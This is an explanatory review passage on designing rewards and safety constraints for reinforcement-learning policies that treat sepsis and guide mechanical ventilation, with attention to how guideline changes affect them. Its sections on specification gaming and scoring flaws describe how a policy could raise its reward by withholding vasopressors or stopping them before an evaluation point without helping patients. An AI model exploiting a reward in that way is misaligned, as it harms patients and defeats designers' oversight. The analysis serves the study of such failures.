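People can also confuse later evidence about a treatment with the outcome of a single patient. In NICE-SUGAR, 27.5% of patients died under tight glucose control and 24.9% died under moderate control. If one patient were picked at random from each group, both would live or both would die in about 61% of such pairs. Only the patient under moderate control would live in about 21%, and only the patient under tight control would live in about 18%. When the two outcomes differ, the survivor is therefore the patient who got the worse treatment 47% of the time. One patient's survival is very weak evidence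 that the doctor chose well.

A past decision was right if it had the best expected outcome given the evidence then available, even if the patient died. A doctor who kept glucose tightly controlled in a surgical unit in 2003 had the support of a large randomised trial and could not have known what NICE-SUGAR would find. Judging by the later finding would unfairly blame that doctor and would praise a colleague for luck if they had avoided tight control only because they had never read the earlier trial.

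Revising a policy is a different task, because the policy will treat future patients. Its designers know about NICE-SUGAR and should use that evidence. If they kept tight glucose control because it was reasonable in 2003, they would expose those patients to an avoidable risk.

The guideline in force may also lag behind the available evidence. A doctor who aimed for a MAP of 60–65 mm Hg in a 70-year-old in 2023 departed from the 2021 edition's single target, but could already have cited the main trial behind the 2026 range. An auditor who checked only the guideline would count that decision as an error.

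### A patient still poorly perfused after 30 mL/kg

The hypothetical 70-year-old man has received his 2.1 litres of fluid, or 30 mL/kg. His skin is still mottled and his lactate has barely fallen. His doctors can keep giving fluid freely (a liberal strategy) or limit it and rely more on vasopressors (a restrictive strategy). According to Guideline Central, the previous edition found insufficient evidence to recommend either one. The 2026 panel suggests either strategy, depending on the patient and the health system.

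The panel pooled four trials with 3,320 patients and found a risk ratio for death of 1.00 with the restrictive strategy (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.10). The need for dialysis or similar kidney support was also nearly the same (risk ratio 0.99, 0.83 to 1.19). If 30% of patients died under the liberal strategy, the confidence interval would be consistent with about 27% to 33% dying under the restrictive one. A large average difference is therefore unlikely, but a small one remains possible. Definitions of liberal and restrictive also varied widely between the trials, and an average of no effect could hide benefit for some patients and harm for others.

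Under the guideline in force, both strategies are correct, but the choice between them should depend on factors such as heart failure and the availability of monitored beds. A policy that gave every patient the same strategy would always choose a permitted action but would ignore these factors.

The guideline accepts both strategies for this man, but scoring policies by their agreement with clinicians would favour one that always chose the more popular strategy. Suppose 60% of experienced doctors would choose the liberal strategy and 40% the restrictive one. A policy that always chose the liberal strategy would agree with a randomly chosen doctor 60% of the time, while a policy that reproduced the doctors' own mix would agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

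The strategies have equal expected survival on average, so other considerations can decide between them. Extra fluid would be more dangerous for the man if he had heart failure. Prescott and colleagues note that fluid overload is more dangerous where ventilators are scarce, which favours the restrictive strategy. But a hospital with few monitored beds may struggle to give vasopressors safely, which favours the liberal one.

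If a future trial showed fewer deaths with the restrictive strategy in patients like him, designers should revise a policy that favors the liberal one. A doctor who chose the liberal strategy in 2026, when there was no particular reason against it, would still have made a sound decision.

For this man, then, the correct treatment is a set of two actions. One way to define such a set for a patient in state s is

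C(s) = { a : E[U | do(a), s] ≥ max over a′ of E[U | do(a′), s] − ε }

The notation do(a) means that doctors actually give treatment a, as in a trial. The set contains every action whose expected utility is within a small margin, ε, of the best, and the size of that margin is a value judgement. The set still excludes some actions, such as leaving his poor circulation untreated. Some learned policies return sets like this for a clinician to choose from. An evaluation that allows only one right answer will count some acceptable decisions as mistakes.

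### Intended, written and learned behaviour

Once people have chosen a standard, they still have to express it in a form that a program can learn from. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) credits Ortega and Maini (2018) with distinguishing the ideal specification, which is what the designer intended, from the design specification, which is what the designer implements. *AI and safety* (Alexander, 2018) attributes a third term, revealed specification, to DeepMind's safety blog. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) defines it as the behaviour that people observe once a system is in use. For a treatment policy, the three specifications correspond to intended, written and learned behaviour.

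Any two of them can differ. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call behaviour "specification gaming" when it satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. The written objective is then a poor statement of what its designers wanted. DeepMind (2022) describes a different failure, goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal despite training with a correct specification.

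A guideline change affects each kind of behaviour differently. Suppose that in 2022 a hospital wanted a policy to keep MAP where the guideline advised, and its programmers penalised every reading below 65 mm Hg. In March 2026 the guideline panel suggested a target of 60 to 65 mm Hg for patients aged 65 or over.

If a hospital wants its learned policy to follow the current guideline, the intended behaviour changes when the hospital adopts a new edition. If the hospital instead wants the best expected outcome for patients, its aim stays the same, and the new edition is only evidence about how to achieve it.

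The written behaviour changes only when someone edits the penalty. Until then, the policy loses reward whenever the 70-year-old man's MAP is 62, which is within his doctors' current target range.

The learned behaviour changes even later, if it changes at all. Editing the penalty does not change a policy that has already been trained, so until someone retrains it, the policy will keep recommending norepinephrine to raise the patient's mean arterial pressure to 65 mmHg. Retraining may not be enough if the records include few older patients whom doctors deliberately kept between 60 and 65. Someone who inspected only the code would see the 2026 range, even though the policy in use still aimed for 65.

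## How is the goal of treatment written as a reward?

One way to express a treatment goal as a number is to give a penalty for each reading below 65 mm Hg. Researchers have also built sepsis rewards from survival, organ-failure scores, lactate and vital signs, and more recently from doctors' notes. Every such formula contains medical judgements, because it sets how much weight each factor gets relative to the others.

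### From survival to blood pressure

The simplest reward is zero until the last step:

r = +R if the patient survives, −R if the patient dies, and 0 at every earlier step

R is 100 in some studies and 15 in others. The formula captures what most people care about first, but it gives the algorithm only one signal per stay. *MEDR* (Xu, Habib and colleagues, 2026) points out that an algorithm that learns only from the outcome can credit the wrong actions, because one patient's survival is weak evidence of good treatment.

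Many designers add rewards along the way. One much-copied formula comes from Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, who divided the records of 17,898 patients into four-hour windows:

r = C₀ · 1[SOFA′ = SOFA and SOFA′ > 0] + C₁ · (SOFA′ − SOFA) + C₂ · tanh(lactate′ − lactate)

The prime marks the value in the next window. The expression 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so the C₀ term applies only when the SOFA score stays the same and is above zero. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, which keeps the lactate term between −2 and 2. After trying several settings, Raghu and colleagues chose C₀ = −0.025, C₁ = −0.125 and C₂ = −2, with a final reward of +15 if the patient survived the intensive-care stay and −15 if the patient died. They wanted the intermediate rewards to be too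 small to outweigh the final one.

These constants give lactate far more weight than the SOFA score. A rise of 1 mmol/L in lactate lowers the reward by 2 × tanh(1), or about 1.52, while a one-point rise in SOFA lowers it by 0.125. SOFA would have to rise by about 12 points, half its full scale, to have the same effect. The rewards for survival and death differ by 30, so, ignoring discounting, the same rise in lactate is equivalent to a drop of about five percentage points in the chance of survival. Raghu and colleagues explain why they capped the lactate term but give no clinical argument for these ratios.

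Because of the cap, the formula rewards something other than net improvement. If a patient's lactate jumps by 3 mmol/L in one window, the penalty is about 1.99. If it then falls by 1 mmol/L in each of the next three windows, the rewards add up to about 4.57. Lactate is back at its starting level, but the return has gone up by about 2.6. A policy can't easily push lactate up and down like this.

Vital signs can also supply frequent rewards. NEWS2 (the National Early Warning Score 2) combines abnormal vital signs into one measure of risk. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, rescale it to run from 0 to 1 and test the reward

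r = −NEWS2 + (survival reward, at the last step only)

The reward here includes a penalty for every step the patient is ill, and these penalties stop when the patient dies. The final penalty for death therefore has to be larger than the sum of the penalties that an early death would avoid.

A reward can also include blood pressure directly. Drudi, Mollura and Barbieri, in *Analysis of Reward Formulation Based on Mean Arterial Pressure in Reinforcement Learning*, start from a reward for 90-day survival and add a penalty when MAP falls below 65. With a penalty of size w, one way to write this is

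r = −w · 1[MAP < 65] + (survival reward, at the last step only)

### What the formulas leave out

A reward based only on survival is the same for a patient who walks home and one who leaves on permanent dialysis. In the formula from Raghu and colleagues, complete kidney failure would count for at most 4 SOFA points, or 0.5 units, while survival and death are 30 units apart. None of the formulas includes the patient's wishes, so a patient who would refuse months on a ventilator is scored the same as one who would accept them.

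The reward also leaves out most of the harms of treatment. A reward based on survival reflects the side effects of vasopressors only when they cause death. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (Lu, Shahn and colleagues, 2020) adds that vasopressors can have serious long-term effects on the heart and circulation, which short-term changes in a patient's measurements would not reveal.

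Researchers also disagree about when to measure survival. Xu and colleagues measure it at discharge from intensive care, arguing that the reward should depend only on what the policy can control. They fear that penalties for deaths 60 days after discharge would teach a policy that stabilising and discharging patients is a mistake. But under their reward, a patient who dies a week after leaving intensive care counts as a complete success.

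Lu and colleagues tried to include more of what happens later:

U = log(1 + (M − Y)/C) if the patient lives for at least a year

U = log(1 + H/8,760) otherwise

M is the worst possible SOFA score (24), Y is the patient's score at the end of the stay, H is the number of hours survived (a year has 8,760), and C sets the balance between the two aims. A large C was meant to make survival time all that matters, but the printed formula doesn't do this. With C = 100, one of the values tested, a patient who leaves with a SOFA score of 4 and lives for more than a year earns log(1.2), about 0.18, while a patient who dies after six months earns log(1.5), about 0.41. The code may differ from the printed formula, but a policy that maximised the printed version would favour the earlier death.

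### When treatment changes the score

SOFA predicts death well, which makes it an attractive basis for a reward. In *Does SOFA-2 improve mortality prediction in sepsis?*, Deveci, Boran and colleagues (2026) studied 222 patients and found an area under the curve of 0.843 for death in intensive care, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of that accuracy probably comes from treatment, since 84.4% of the patients who died had needed vasopressors, compared with 21.3% of the survivors. Vasopressor use predicts death because sicker patients need these drugs, so withholding them wouldn't necessarily make anyone safer.

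The scoring rules nevertheless count the drug as a deterioration. In the original SOFA, a MAP below 70 without drugs scores 1 point for circulation. Norepinephrine scores 3 points up to 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute and 4 points above that. Suppose the 70-year-old starts with a MAP of 54 and 1 point. After an hour on norepinephrine at 0.08, his MAP has improved to 66, but his score has worsened by 2 points to 3.

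Under the formula from Raghu and colleagues, those 2 points lower the reward by 0.25, while a 0.5 mmol/L fall in lactate would raise it by 0.92, so the flaw is minor there. It matters more when SOFA is the entire reward, as in *Offline Deep Q∗ Estimation with Diffusion Models*, whose policy outscored clinicians by an average of 0.26 points in simulation. If its SOFA scores follow the standard rules, a policy could gain that much without improving any organ's function, by withholding low-dose norepinephrine in 13% of steps from patients whose MAP would then be below 70.

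Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *MedGym*, state openly that the score depends on the treatment as well as on the patient. MedGym is a simulated environment for comparing policies, and its sepsis reward is

b = −SOFA(x, u) − λ · Vaso(u)

where x is the patient's state, u is the treatment and λ sets the size of an extra penalty on the vasopressor dose. The penalty is meant to discourage needlessly aggressive use. But the dose already makes up the whole circulation part of this SOFA score, and MAP is not among the six state variables. The immediate reward is therefore always highest with no vasopressor, and the drug can pay off only through later effects on other organs. Wang and colleagues also compare policies by their SOFA score at 96 hours, which a policy could improve by stopping the drug just before the end.

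NEWS2 has the opposite bias. It includes blood pressure but not the vasopressor that maintains it, so giving a vasopressor can improve a patient's NEWS2 score and worsen their SOFA score.

Changes in practice also alter what a SOFA-based reward means. *External validation of a modified cardiovascular sequential organ failure assessment score* traces the score to a time when doctors preferred dopamine and used vasopressors more sparingly. Doctors who now start norepinephrine earlier raise their patients' scores earlier. *Innate Immune Response After Cardiac Arrest (INNATUS)*, a study protocol, extends the circulation scale to 6 points because heavier vasopressor use had made the original scale worse at detecting circulatory failure.

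Adding a second drug can lower a patient's SOFA score. The original score counts only dopamine, dobutamine, epinephrine and norepinephrine, but according to *The SOFA score*, doctors now commonly add vasopressin to reduce the norepinephrine dose. If vasopressin lets them cut norepinephrine from 0.12 to 0.09, the patient's score drops from 4 to 3 even though the patient is receiving two drugs instead of one.

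SOFA-2, the 2025 revision, reduces that problem by counting vasopressin. Ranzani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, combined expert votes with data from 3.3 million patients in nine countries. *Prognostic discrimination of SOFA-2 vs. SOFA-1 and incremental information from cardiovascular scoring* gives the new rules for patients who receive only dopamine to support their blood pressure. They score 2 points for doses up to 20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, 3 points up to 40 and 4 points above that. The original rules gave 4 points for any dose above 15, so a patient on 16 drops from 4 points to 2. Some scores for other organs also fall. A ventilated patient whose ratio of blood oxygen to inspired oxygen is 180 goes from 3 points to 2, and one with a bilirubin of 2.5 mg/dL, a sign of liver trouble, goes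 from 2 to 1.

SOFA-2 predicts death about as well as the original score. Ranzani and colleagues report an area under the curve of 0.79 for SOFA-2 and 0.77 for the original, and Deveci and colleagues found 0.845 and 0.843. But a reward depends on when the score changes and by how much, and SOFA-2 alters both. Putting SOFA-2 into the formula from Raghu and colleagues with the old constants would give the policy a different objective under the same name. The vasopressor dose would still affect the score directly, so starting the drug could count as a deterioration.

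### An older patient with a MAP of 62

A guideline change can reverse a reward's preference between two treatments. Suppose a reward subtracts 1 for every hour that MAP is below 65 and 0.5 for every hour of extra norepinephrine. Suppose also that a 70-year-old's MAP would be 62 for the next six hours without the extra drug, and that the drug would correct it immediately.

| Reward | Return without extra drug | Return with extra drug | Favoured choice |
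|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty below 65 | −6 | −3 | Extra norepinephrine |
| Penalty below 60 | 0 | −3 | No extra norepinephrine |

The 2026 guideline suggests a MAP of 60 to 65 at this age, so a hospital that follows it needs the lower floor.

Changing the MAP threshold from 65 to 60 in the code would not be enough. The lower range applies only to patients aged 65 or older, so the reward must depend on age. The range also has an upper limit. If the reward sets only a minimum, the penalty for using the drug is all that discourages a policy from holding MAP at 75. For a 50-year-old, whose target is still 65, the panel accepts readings within about 5 mm Hg of the target, but the old penalty for low MAP treats a reading of 64 as no better than one of 40.

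The penalty for the drug matters as much as the floor. Under the old reward, with a penalty of 0.5 an hour, an hour at 62 is twice as bad as an hour of extra norepinephrine. At 1.5 an hour, the old reward would have favoured giving no extra drug (−6 against −9). The guideline doesn't supply this number, so someone has to choose it. If the same reward gives 100 for survival and 0 for death, the three-unit gap in the first row of the table counts as much as a difference of three percentage points in the chance of survival.

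### Potential-based shaping

A technique called potential-based shaping lets designers add intermediate rewards without changing the goal, at least in theory. Xu and colleagues credit the proof to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999). The designer picks any function Φ of the patient's state, called a potential, and adds this term to the reward at each step:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For example, let Φ be 5 when MAP is on target and 0 when it isn't, and take γ = 1 for simplicity. Bringing MAP to target adds 5 to the reward, and letting it drift off target again subtracts 5. These two changes sum to zero, unlike those for the rise and fall in lactate described above.

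Over a stay of T steps, the discounted terms cancel in pairs:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of the stay, only −Φ(s₀) remains. It depends on the patient's condition at the start, which no later action can change. The same argument works from any later state, so

Q_shaped(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Every action in state s loses the same amount. The ranking of actions stays the same, and so does the best policy.

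A guideline target therefore looks like a safe choice for Φ. Even if the target were out of date, an algorithm that knew the decision process exactly would still find the policy that is best under the original reward. (A designer who wants the target to be binding has to restrict the permitted actions instead.)

Hospital records don't provide exact knowledge. Suppose an algorithm keeps a table of values and starts every shaped value at zero. By the equation above, this is the same as starting the ordinary values at Φ. Learning corrects this initial guess where the records contain many patients, but much of it can remain where they contain few, such as older patients whose MAP doctors deliberately kept between 60 and 65. If Φ contains the 2021 target, an action that leads to a MAP of 66 may look up to 5 units better than one that leads to 62, even though no patient's outcome supports the difference.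 Neural networks don't store values in a table, but they have to extrapolate where data are scarce, and shaping changes the numbers they extrapolate from.

Ordinary programming choices, such as clipping the shaped reward or passing it through tanh, can also stop the terms from cancelling. Many sepsis datasets end 48 hours after onset, often before the patient leaves hospital. If the potential isn't set to zero at that point, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) rewards an on-target MAP at hour 48, whatever happens to the patient afterwards.

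The proof protects only the original reward, so shaping can't repair a bad one. Xu and colleagues recognise this and leave mortality out of their reward altogether:

R = [γΦ(s′, t+1) − Φ(s, t)] − λ · C(a)

Here Φ measures how close the patient is to healthy ranges, giving less weight to old measurements and shrinking as the stay goes on. C is the size of the treatment, and λ sets the penalty for it. With no other reward in the formula, the cancellation above leaves a return equal to the discounted final potential, minus the initial potential, minus the treatment penalties. For a stay of a given length, this return does not depend on when the patient stabilised. This suggests that the shrinking potential does not force a policy to stabilise patients early, contrary to what Xu and colleagues argue. As the final potential shrinks towards zero, the best strategy comes closer to giving as little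 treatment as possible.

Their policies give lower doses than policies trained on hand-written rewards. The training method also keeps their policies close to what clinicians did, which probably prevents them from withholding treatment altogether.

### Experiments that change the reward

Several groups have trained policies on the same patients with different rewards. Lu and colleagues used 7,956 patients from MIMIC-III. Their short-term reward was the hourly fall in a neural network's estimate of the log-odds of death within 30 days. When they replaced it with the long-term reward U, the policy chose high fluid doses more often at every value of C. At C = 100, it chose the maximum dose 40% of the time, compared with 13% for their main short-term policy and 10% for clinicians.

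The fault in the printed formula may explain part of this result, but chance may explain more. When Lu and colleagues repeated the short-term training from different random starting points, the share of hours without vasopressors ranged from 27% to 48%, although the estimated values of the policies were similar. The long-term policies varied even more. A difference between two single runs could therefore have little to do with the reward.

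*Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment with deep reinforcement* (Yu and Huang, 2023) compares seven rewards on 14,012 patients. Each reward is a weighted sum of changes in certain measurements, and the algorithm infers the weights from clinicians' treatment.

| Measurements in the reward | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|
| SOFA and qSOFA | 14.5% |
| MAP and lactate | 17.2% |
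| Blood oxygen and clotting time | 14.7% |
| SOFA, qSOFA, MAP and lactate | 14.1% |
| SOFA, qSOFA, blood oxygen and clotting time | 13.9% |
| MAP, lactate, blood oxygen and clotting time | 11.3% |
| All of these | 12.2% |
| Clinicians' own treatment | 14.5% |

The estimates span 5.9 percentage points, nearly twice the 3.2-point advantage that Yu and Huang report for their best policy over clinicians. But no patients were treated under these policies. Yu and Huang estimated each policy's return and converted it to mortality using a curve fitted to past records. Each return is in the units of its own reward, and Tan and colleagues consider direct comparisons between such returns ill-posed. The MAP term has no target, so a rise from 90 to 100 counts the same as a rise from 55 to 65.

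Drudi and colleagues trained policies on 20,496 stays, with and without the penalty for a MAP below 65. In patients with low blood pressure, the policy with the penalty gave less fluid and more often chose aggressive vasopressor doses. The lower 95% bound on its estimated value was 88.64, compared with 86.01 for the other policy. The higher figure isn't explained by a more generous reward, since the penalty can only reduce a policy's return. But a lower bound also rises when an estimate becomes less noisy, so the difference may not mean that more patients would survive.

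Xu and colleagues avoided the problem of different units by scoring every policy with one common reward, generated by the language model DeepSeek-R1. They used the same training method throughout, on 7,501 patients with sepsis. Clinicians scored −54.50, a policy trained on survival alone −45.34, one trained on SOFA −13.12, and their own best policy −12.37. The confidence intervals of the last two overlap. The large gap between the survival and SOFA policies is harder to interpret because it depends on what DeepSeek-R1's reward measures. It is also questionable to use a reward written by one language model to evaluate rewards written by others.

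Tan and colleagues used outcomes instead. They trained policies on 25,370 intensive-care stays with one algorithm and four rewards: survival, SOFA with lactate, NEWS2, and a reward learned from discharge summaries. They then tested whether patients did worse when clinicians' doses were further from a policy's advice. For each standard deviation further from the advice, the odds of death were about 1.6 times as high for the summary-based policy and almost unchanged for the survival and SOFA policies. Distance from the summary-based policy also had the strongest link with days free of organ support.

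This test favours policies that recommend little treatment. Doctors give the highest doses to the sickest patients, so those patients' treatment will be furthest from what a low-dose policy recommends, and many of them will die whatever their doctors do. Tan and colleagues adjusted for how ill patients were at the start, but not for how they deteriorated later. They included a random policy as a check, but a policy that always recommended no treatment would have been a better check on this bias.

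### Rewards from notes and language models

The discharge-summary reward addresses some of what survival leaves out. Tan and colleagues had a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read each summary and score the patient's course from 1 to 5. Scores of 1 and 2 are for patients who died, 3 is for survival with severe lasting damage, 4 for partial recovery and 5 for good recovery. They then trained a neural network to assign a reward to each step so that better-scored patients would have higher total rewards. If R_i and R_j are the totals for two patients, the model of preference is

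P(i did better than j) = exp(R_i) / [exp(R_i) + exp(R_j)]

Two equal totals give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 1 gives about 73%. Training gives more weight to pairs with a large gap in scores and to summaries that describe sepsis treatment in detail.

The scoring instructions contain medical and ethical opinions. A sudden early death scores 1 and a prolonged, expected one scores 2, although some patients would prefer the quicker death. The instructions strongly favour a 3 for a move to hospice care, even if the patient wanted it. A 5 requires "timely and effective" management, so the score partly reflects what the language model and the doctor who wrote the summary considered good treatment.

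On 150 summaries, the language model agreed with three clinicians about as well as they agreed with one another (a weighted kappa of 0.910 against 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement). This shows that the model applied the scoring framework much as the clinicians did, but because they all used the same framework, it doesn't show whether the framework is right.

Confounding can also enter the learned reward. The network takes both the patient's state and the treatment as input, and in the records, high doses often go with severe illness and poor outcomes. For patients with a SOFA score below 5, the learned reward consistently penalised higher doses of fluid and vasopressors. The penalty may reflect real harm from overtreatment, or signs of illness that doctors saw but that were not captured in the 48 recorded variables. In the second case, the learned reward would have the same flaw as SOFA,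 which counts the use of a drug as a sign that the patient is getting worse.

The reward from Xu and colleagues relies on medical opinion differently. Language models choose which measurements matter and write the code that scores them. The researchers ask repeatedly, keep the measurements that most answers include, and have clinicians check the choices. Voting removes occasional errors but not an assumption that appears in every answer. If most of a model's training text gives 65 as the target for every adult, repeated answers will probably agree on 65. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that such rewards may inherit biases from the training data or the wording of the prompt.

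Automation makes a reward easier to revise. A hospital could add the 2026 target to the instructions, generate new code and compare it with the old version. The instructions for scoring discharge summaries are just as easy to rewrite, but the summaries date from 2008 to 2019. They would still describe patients treated to earlier targets, and were written by doctors who considered those targets correct.

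## Can guideline recommendations be built in as rules?

A policy that is penalized for ignoring a recommendation will still ignore it when the expected gain exceeds the penalty. To make a recommendation binding, designers can instead restrict what the policy may recommend. This suits recommendations that state a clear limit and apply to nearly every patient. The 2026 sepsis guideline has few of these, since most of its statements are conditional.

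### Penalties and exclusions

The body clears half of a norepinephrine dose within seconds or minutes, so a sudden large change in the infusion can quickly send blood pressure too low or too high, or disturb the heart's rhythm. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) adapted the method of Raghu and colleagues and counted patients with such changes, defined as a vasopressor dose moving in one step between zero and the highest of five levels (median 0.786 micrograms per kilogram per minute, µg/kg/min). Of 2,160 test patients, 57 (2.6%) had such a change under their clinicians and 756 (35%) under the learned policy.

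Jia and colleagues then added the latest dose change to the patient's state and a training penalty for any recommendation that differed from the previous dose by more than 0.75. The number of patients with a jump fell to 170 (7.9%). The modified policy's estimated value was higher than that of the clinicians' treatment but lower than the original policy's.

The penalty misses a change from the lowest non-zero dose level (median 0.04) to the highest, because that change is 0.746, just under the cut-off for a jump. The penalty as printed also depends on which action currently has the highest value, and small adjustments to a neural network usually don't change that. The extra information about the previous dose may therefore explain much of the improvement.

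Even after the change, jumps were three times as common as under clinicians. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) argues that designers shouldn't represent hard clinical exclusions only as large negative rewards, because a large enough expected benefit can outweigh the penalty. Suppose survival earns 100 points and giving a forbidden drug subtracts 20. If the algorithm estimates that the drug raises the chance of survival by 25 percentage points, it will recommend the drug, even if the estimate is wrong because doctors gave the drug mainly to healthier patients.

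In theory, a penalty above 100 would solve this, since no gain in survival could outweigh it, but learning is inexact and a trained policy can still break the rule. *Learning to Behave* (Den Hengst, 2023) compares penalizing forbidden actions with removing them in an example from outside medicine, a program that planned hiring and dismissals at a bank. With a large negative reward for forbidden dismissals, 0.34% of the program's decisions still broke the rule in one task, and none did in another. When the researchers removed the forbidden actions, there were no violations in either task. The program scored lower with removal than with the penalty in the first task (0.74 against 0.87) and about the same in the second (0.75 against 0.74).

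A built-in rule excludes a treatment even when the rule is wrong. A ban on large vasopressor jumps would have blocked the clinicians' treatment of 57 patients, some of whom may have collapsed suddenly. Others may have had no abrupt change in dose, because the method that Jia and colleagues adapted uses four-hour steps, and a gradual rise at the bedside can appear as a jump from one step to the next.

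### Removing forbidden actions

The fullest attempt to build a guideline into a treatment policy is *Guideline-informed reinforcement learning for mechanical ventilation in critical care* (den Hengst, Otten and colleagues, 2024), which uses MIMIC-III records covering 10,581 periods of ventilation and 165,275 decisions. Den Hengst's thesis gives the details. Each action combines a tidal volume (the air in each breath), an oxygen concentration and a PEEP (the pressure that remains in the lungs after breathing out). Each of these three settings has seven levels, which makes 343 possible actions.

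The guideline came from a trial in which smaller breaths markedly reduced deaths among patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. It starts patients on breaths of 6 mL per kilogram of ideal body weight and pairs each oxygen concentration with certain levels of PEEP, the pressure kept in the lungs at the end of a breath. The researchers turned these recommendations into an upper limit of 8.5 mL/kg on breath size and a list of permitted ranges, such as 40% to just under 60% oxygen with a PEEP of 4 to 8.

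They enforced these limits in two ways. One is to train the policy as usual and then delete the forbidden actions:

π_C(a | s) = π(a | s) / (total probability of permitted actions in s) if a is permitted, and 0 otherwise

If a policy assigns 50% probability to a forbidden setting and 30% and 20% to two permitted ones, the permitted settings end up with 60% and 40%. If all the probability is on forbidden settings, the formula divides by zero and the system needs a fallback.

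The other way is to apply the limits during training, so that the algorithm considers only permitted future actions:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max over permitted a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

Applying the limits during training matters because a policy chooses each treatment partly for the steps that can follow it. Suppose treatment A leads to a state where the best next step is worth 90 but forbidden, and the best permitted step is worth 60. Treatment B leads to a state with a permitted step worth 80. A policy trained without the limits chooses A and gets only 60 once they are applied, whereas a policy trained with them chooses B and gets 80.

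The resulting policies comply with the encoded rules by design. Compliance reduced estimated reward only slightly, and in a model-based evaluation, estimated 90-day survival was still higher under the policies than under clinicians' treatment. But the effective sample size was low, so few patients in the records received treatment similar to what the policies recommend. Shaping rewards for guideline targets that a ventilator can't set directly, such as blood oxygen and acidity, showed no benefit.

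Even a numerical guideline is easy to mistranslate into a rule. In the thesis, a setting complies if it satisfies any one clause, and the table lists the tidal-volume limit as a separate clause. Taken literally, this rule would allow a breath of 12 mL/kg as long as the oxygen and pressure settings matched a permitted pair. The code presumably requires both the volume limit and a permitted pair, but someone who copied the printed rule would lose the guideline's protection against large breaths.

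### Limits on average cost

Constrained optimisation keeps safety separate from the reward. The designer defines a cost, such as 1 for each hour of low blood pressure, and a limit d:

maximise J_reward(π) subject to J_cost(π) ≤ d

A common way to solve this is to subtract λ times the cost from the reward and adjust λ during training. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the update

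λ ← max(0, λ + η · (average cost − d))

where η is a step size. If the limit is 0.05, the current average cost is 0.15 and η is 2, λ rises by 0.2 and violations become more expensive. Once the average drops below the limit, λ falls again. The designer chooses an acceptable level of cost, and the algorithm works out the penalty needed to reach it.

However, the limit applies to an average. A policy could keep low blood pressure to 5% of all hours by letting every patient have it for 5% of their stay, or by letting one patient in 20 have it for their entire stay. Zhao warns that limits on averages may be insufficient when a rare violation is severe, and suggests that limits on individual actions may be necessary.

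*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies cost limits to sepsis treatment and adds another limit on straying from the data. A classifier flags combinations of patient state and treatment that lie outside the records, and the policy may enter them only rarely. Yan and colleagues prove that a policy within this limit will stay inside the range of the data with high probability for a set number of steps. The proof covers one type of classifier, but their experiments use simpler approximations.

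The permitted region is described as clinically validated, but it only shows which treatments clinicians have already used. A treatment that a panel recommends for the first time may fall outside it, however strong the evidence. Designers therefore need to record why each action is excluded, because a new guideline can remove a medical objection but can't supply missing data.

### Filters and sets of acceptable actions

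A filter, or shield, is a separate program that checks each recommendation before anyone sees it. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, writes the combination as

π_safe(s) = π(s) if π(s) is in A_safe(s), and otherwise a substitute from A_safe(s)

A_safe(s) is the list of permitted actions for a patient in state s. Because the list is separate from the policy, staff can edit it without retraining, and the next recommendation will follow the new version. But the policy still plans as if the old list applied, so its recommendations can lead to the kind of dead end described above for treatment A.

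A filter can also only block a treatment that the policy's actions specify. The sepsis policies that Sun and Tang train set only a total volume of fluid, without distinguishing starch from salt solution, so a filter couldn't enforce even the 2026 panel's strong recommendation against starch solutions.

Set-valued policies instead return several actions for the clinician to choose from. Sun and Tang cite one sepsis-related proposal, *Clinician-in-the-loop decision making*. A simple version offers every action whose estimated value is within a margin ε of the best, which suits choices like liberal versus restrictive fluid strategies. But small losses can add up. Suppose values are on a 100-point survival scale and ε is 1. A three-day stay with a decision every four hours has 18 decisions, so a clinician who always chose the weakest option could lose up to 18 points. The designer can use a smaller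 ε or train the policy on the assumption that clinicians may choose any action in the set.

| Technique | Does every recommendation obey the rule? | Can staff edit it without retraining? |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden actions removed during training | Yes | No |
| Limit on average cost | No, only the average does | No |
| Filter after training | Yes | Yes, though the policy hasn't planned for the new rule |
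| Set of near-equivalent actions | Only if a filter also checks the set | Yes, unless training assumed a particular ε |

### What formal verification proves

Formal verification can calculate how a finished policy behaves in a model of patients without sampling simulated stays. COOL-MC, the tool that Gross uses, finds every state the policy can reach and the probability of each transition. A second program, Storm, then computes the exact probability of outcomes such as survival.

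The model is ICU-Sepsis, a benchmark built from about 17,000 patient records in MIMIC-III. It has 716 clinical states, an extra starting state and 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. Gross first calculated the range of survival probabilities a policy could achieve in it, from 63.3% for the worst possible policy to 87.51% for the best.

Gross then trained a neural network to copy the best policy and refined it over 25,000 simulated stays. During refinement, a filter replaced any action that was not optimal in the model with one that was. The filter contained no guideline rules. The finished policy also had a survival probability of 87.51%, which is unsurprising given this training.

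The proof therefore applies to a table of probabilities estimated from care between 2001 and 2012. It doesn't show that 87.51% of real patients would survive, and Gross says the results should not guide clinical practice. The analysis did reveal a weakness that isn't visible in the survival figure. In 93.4% of states, the policy's most important input was the fluid given in the previous four hours. The policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose rather than respond to the patient's condition.

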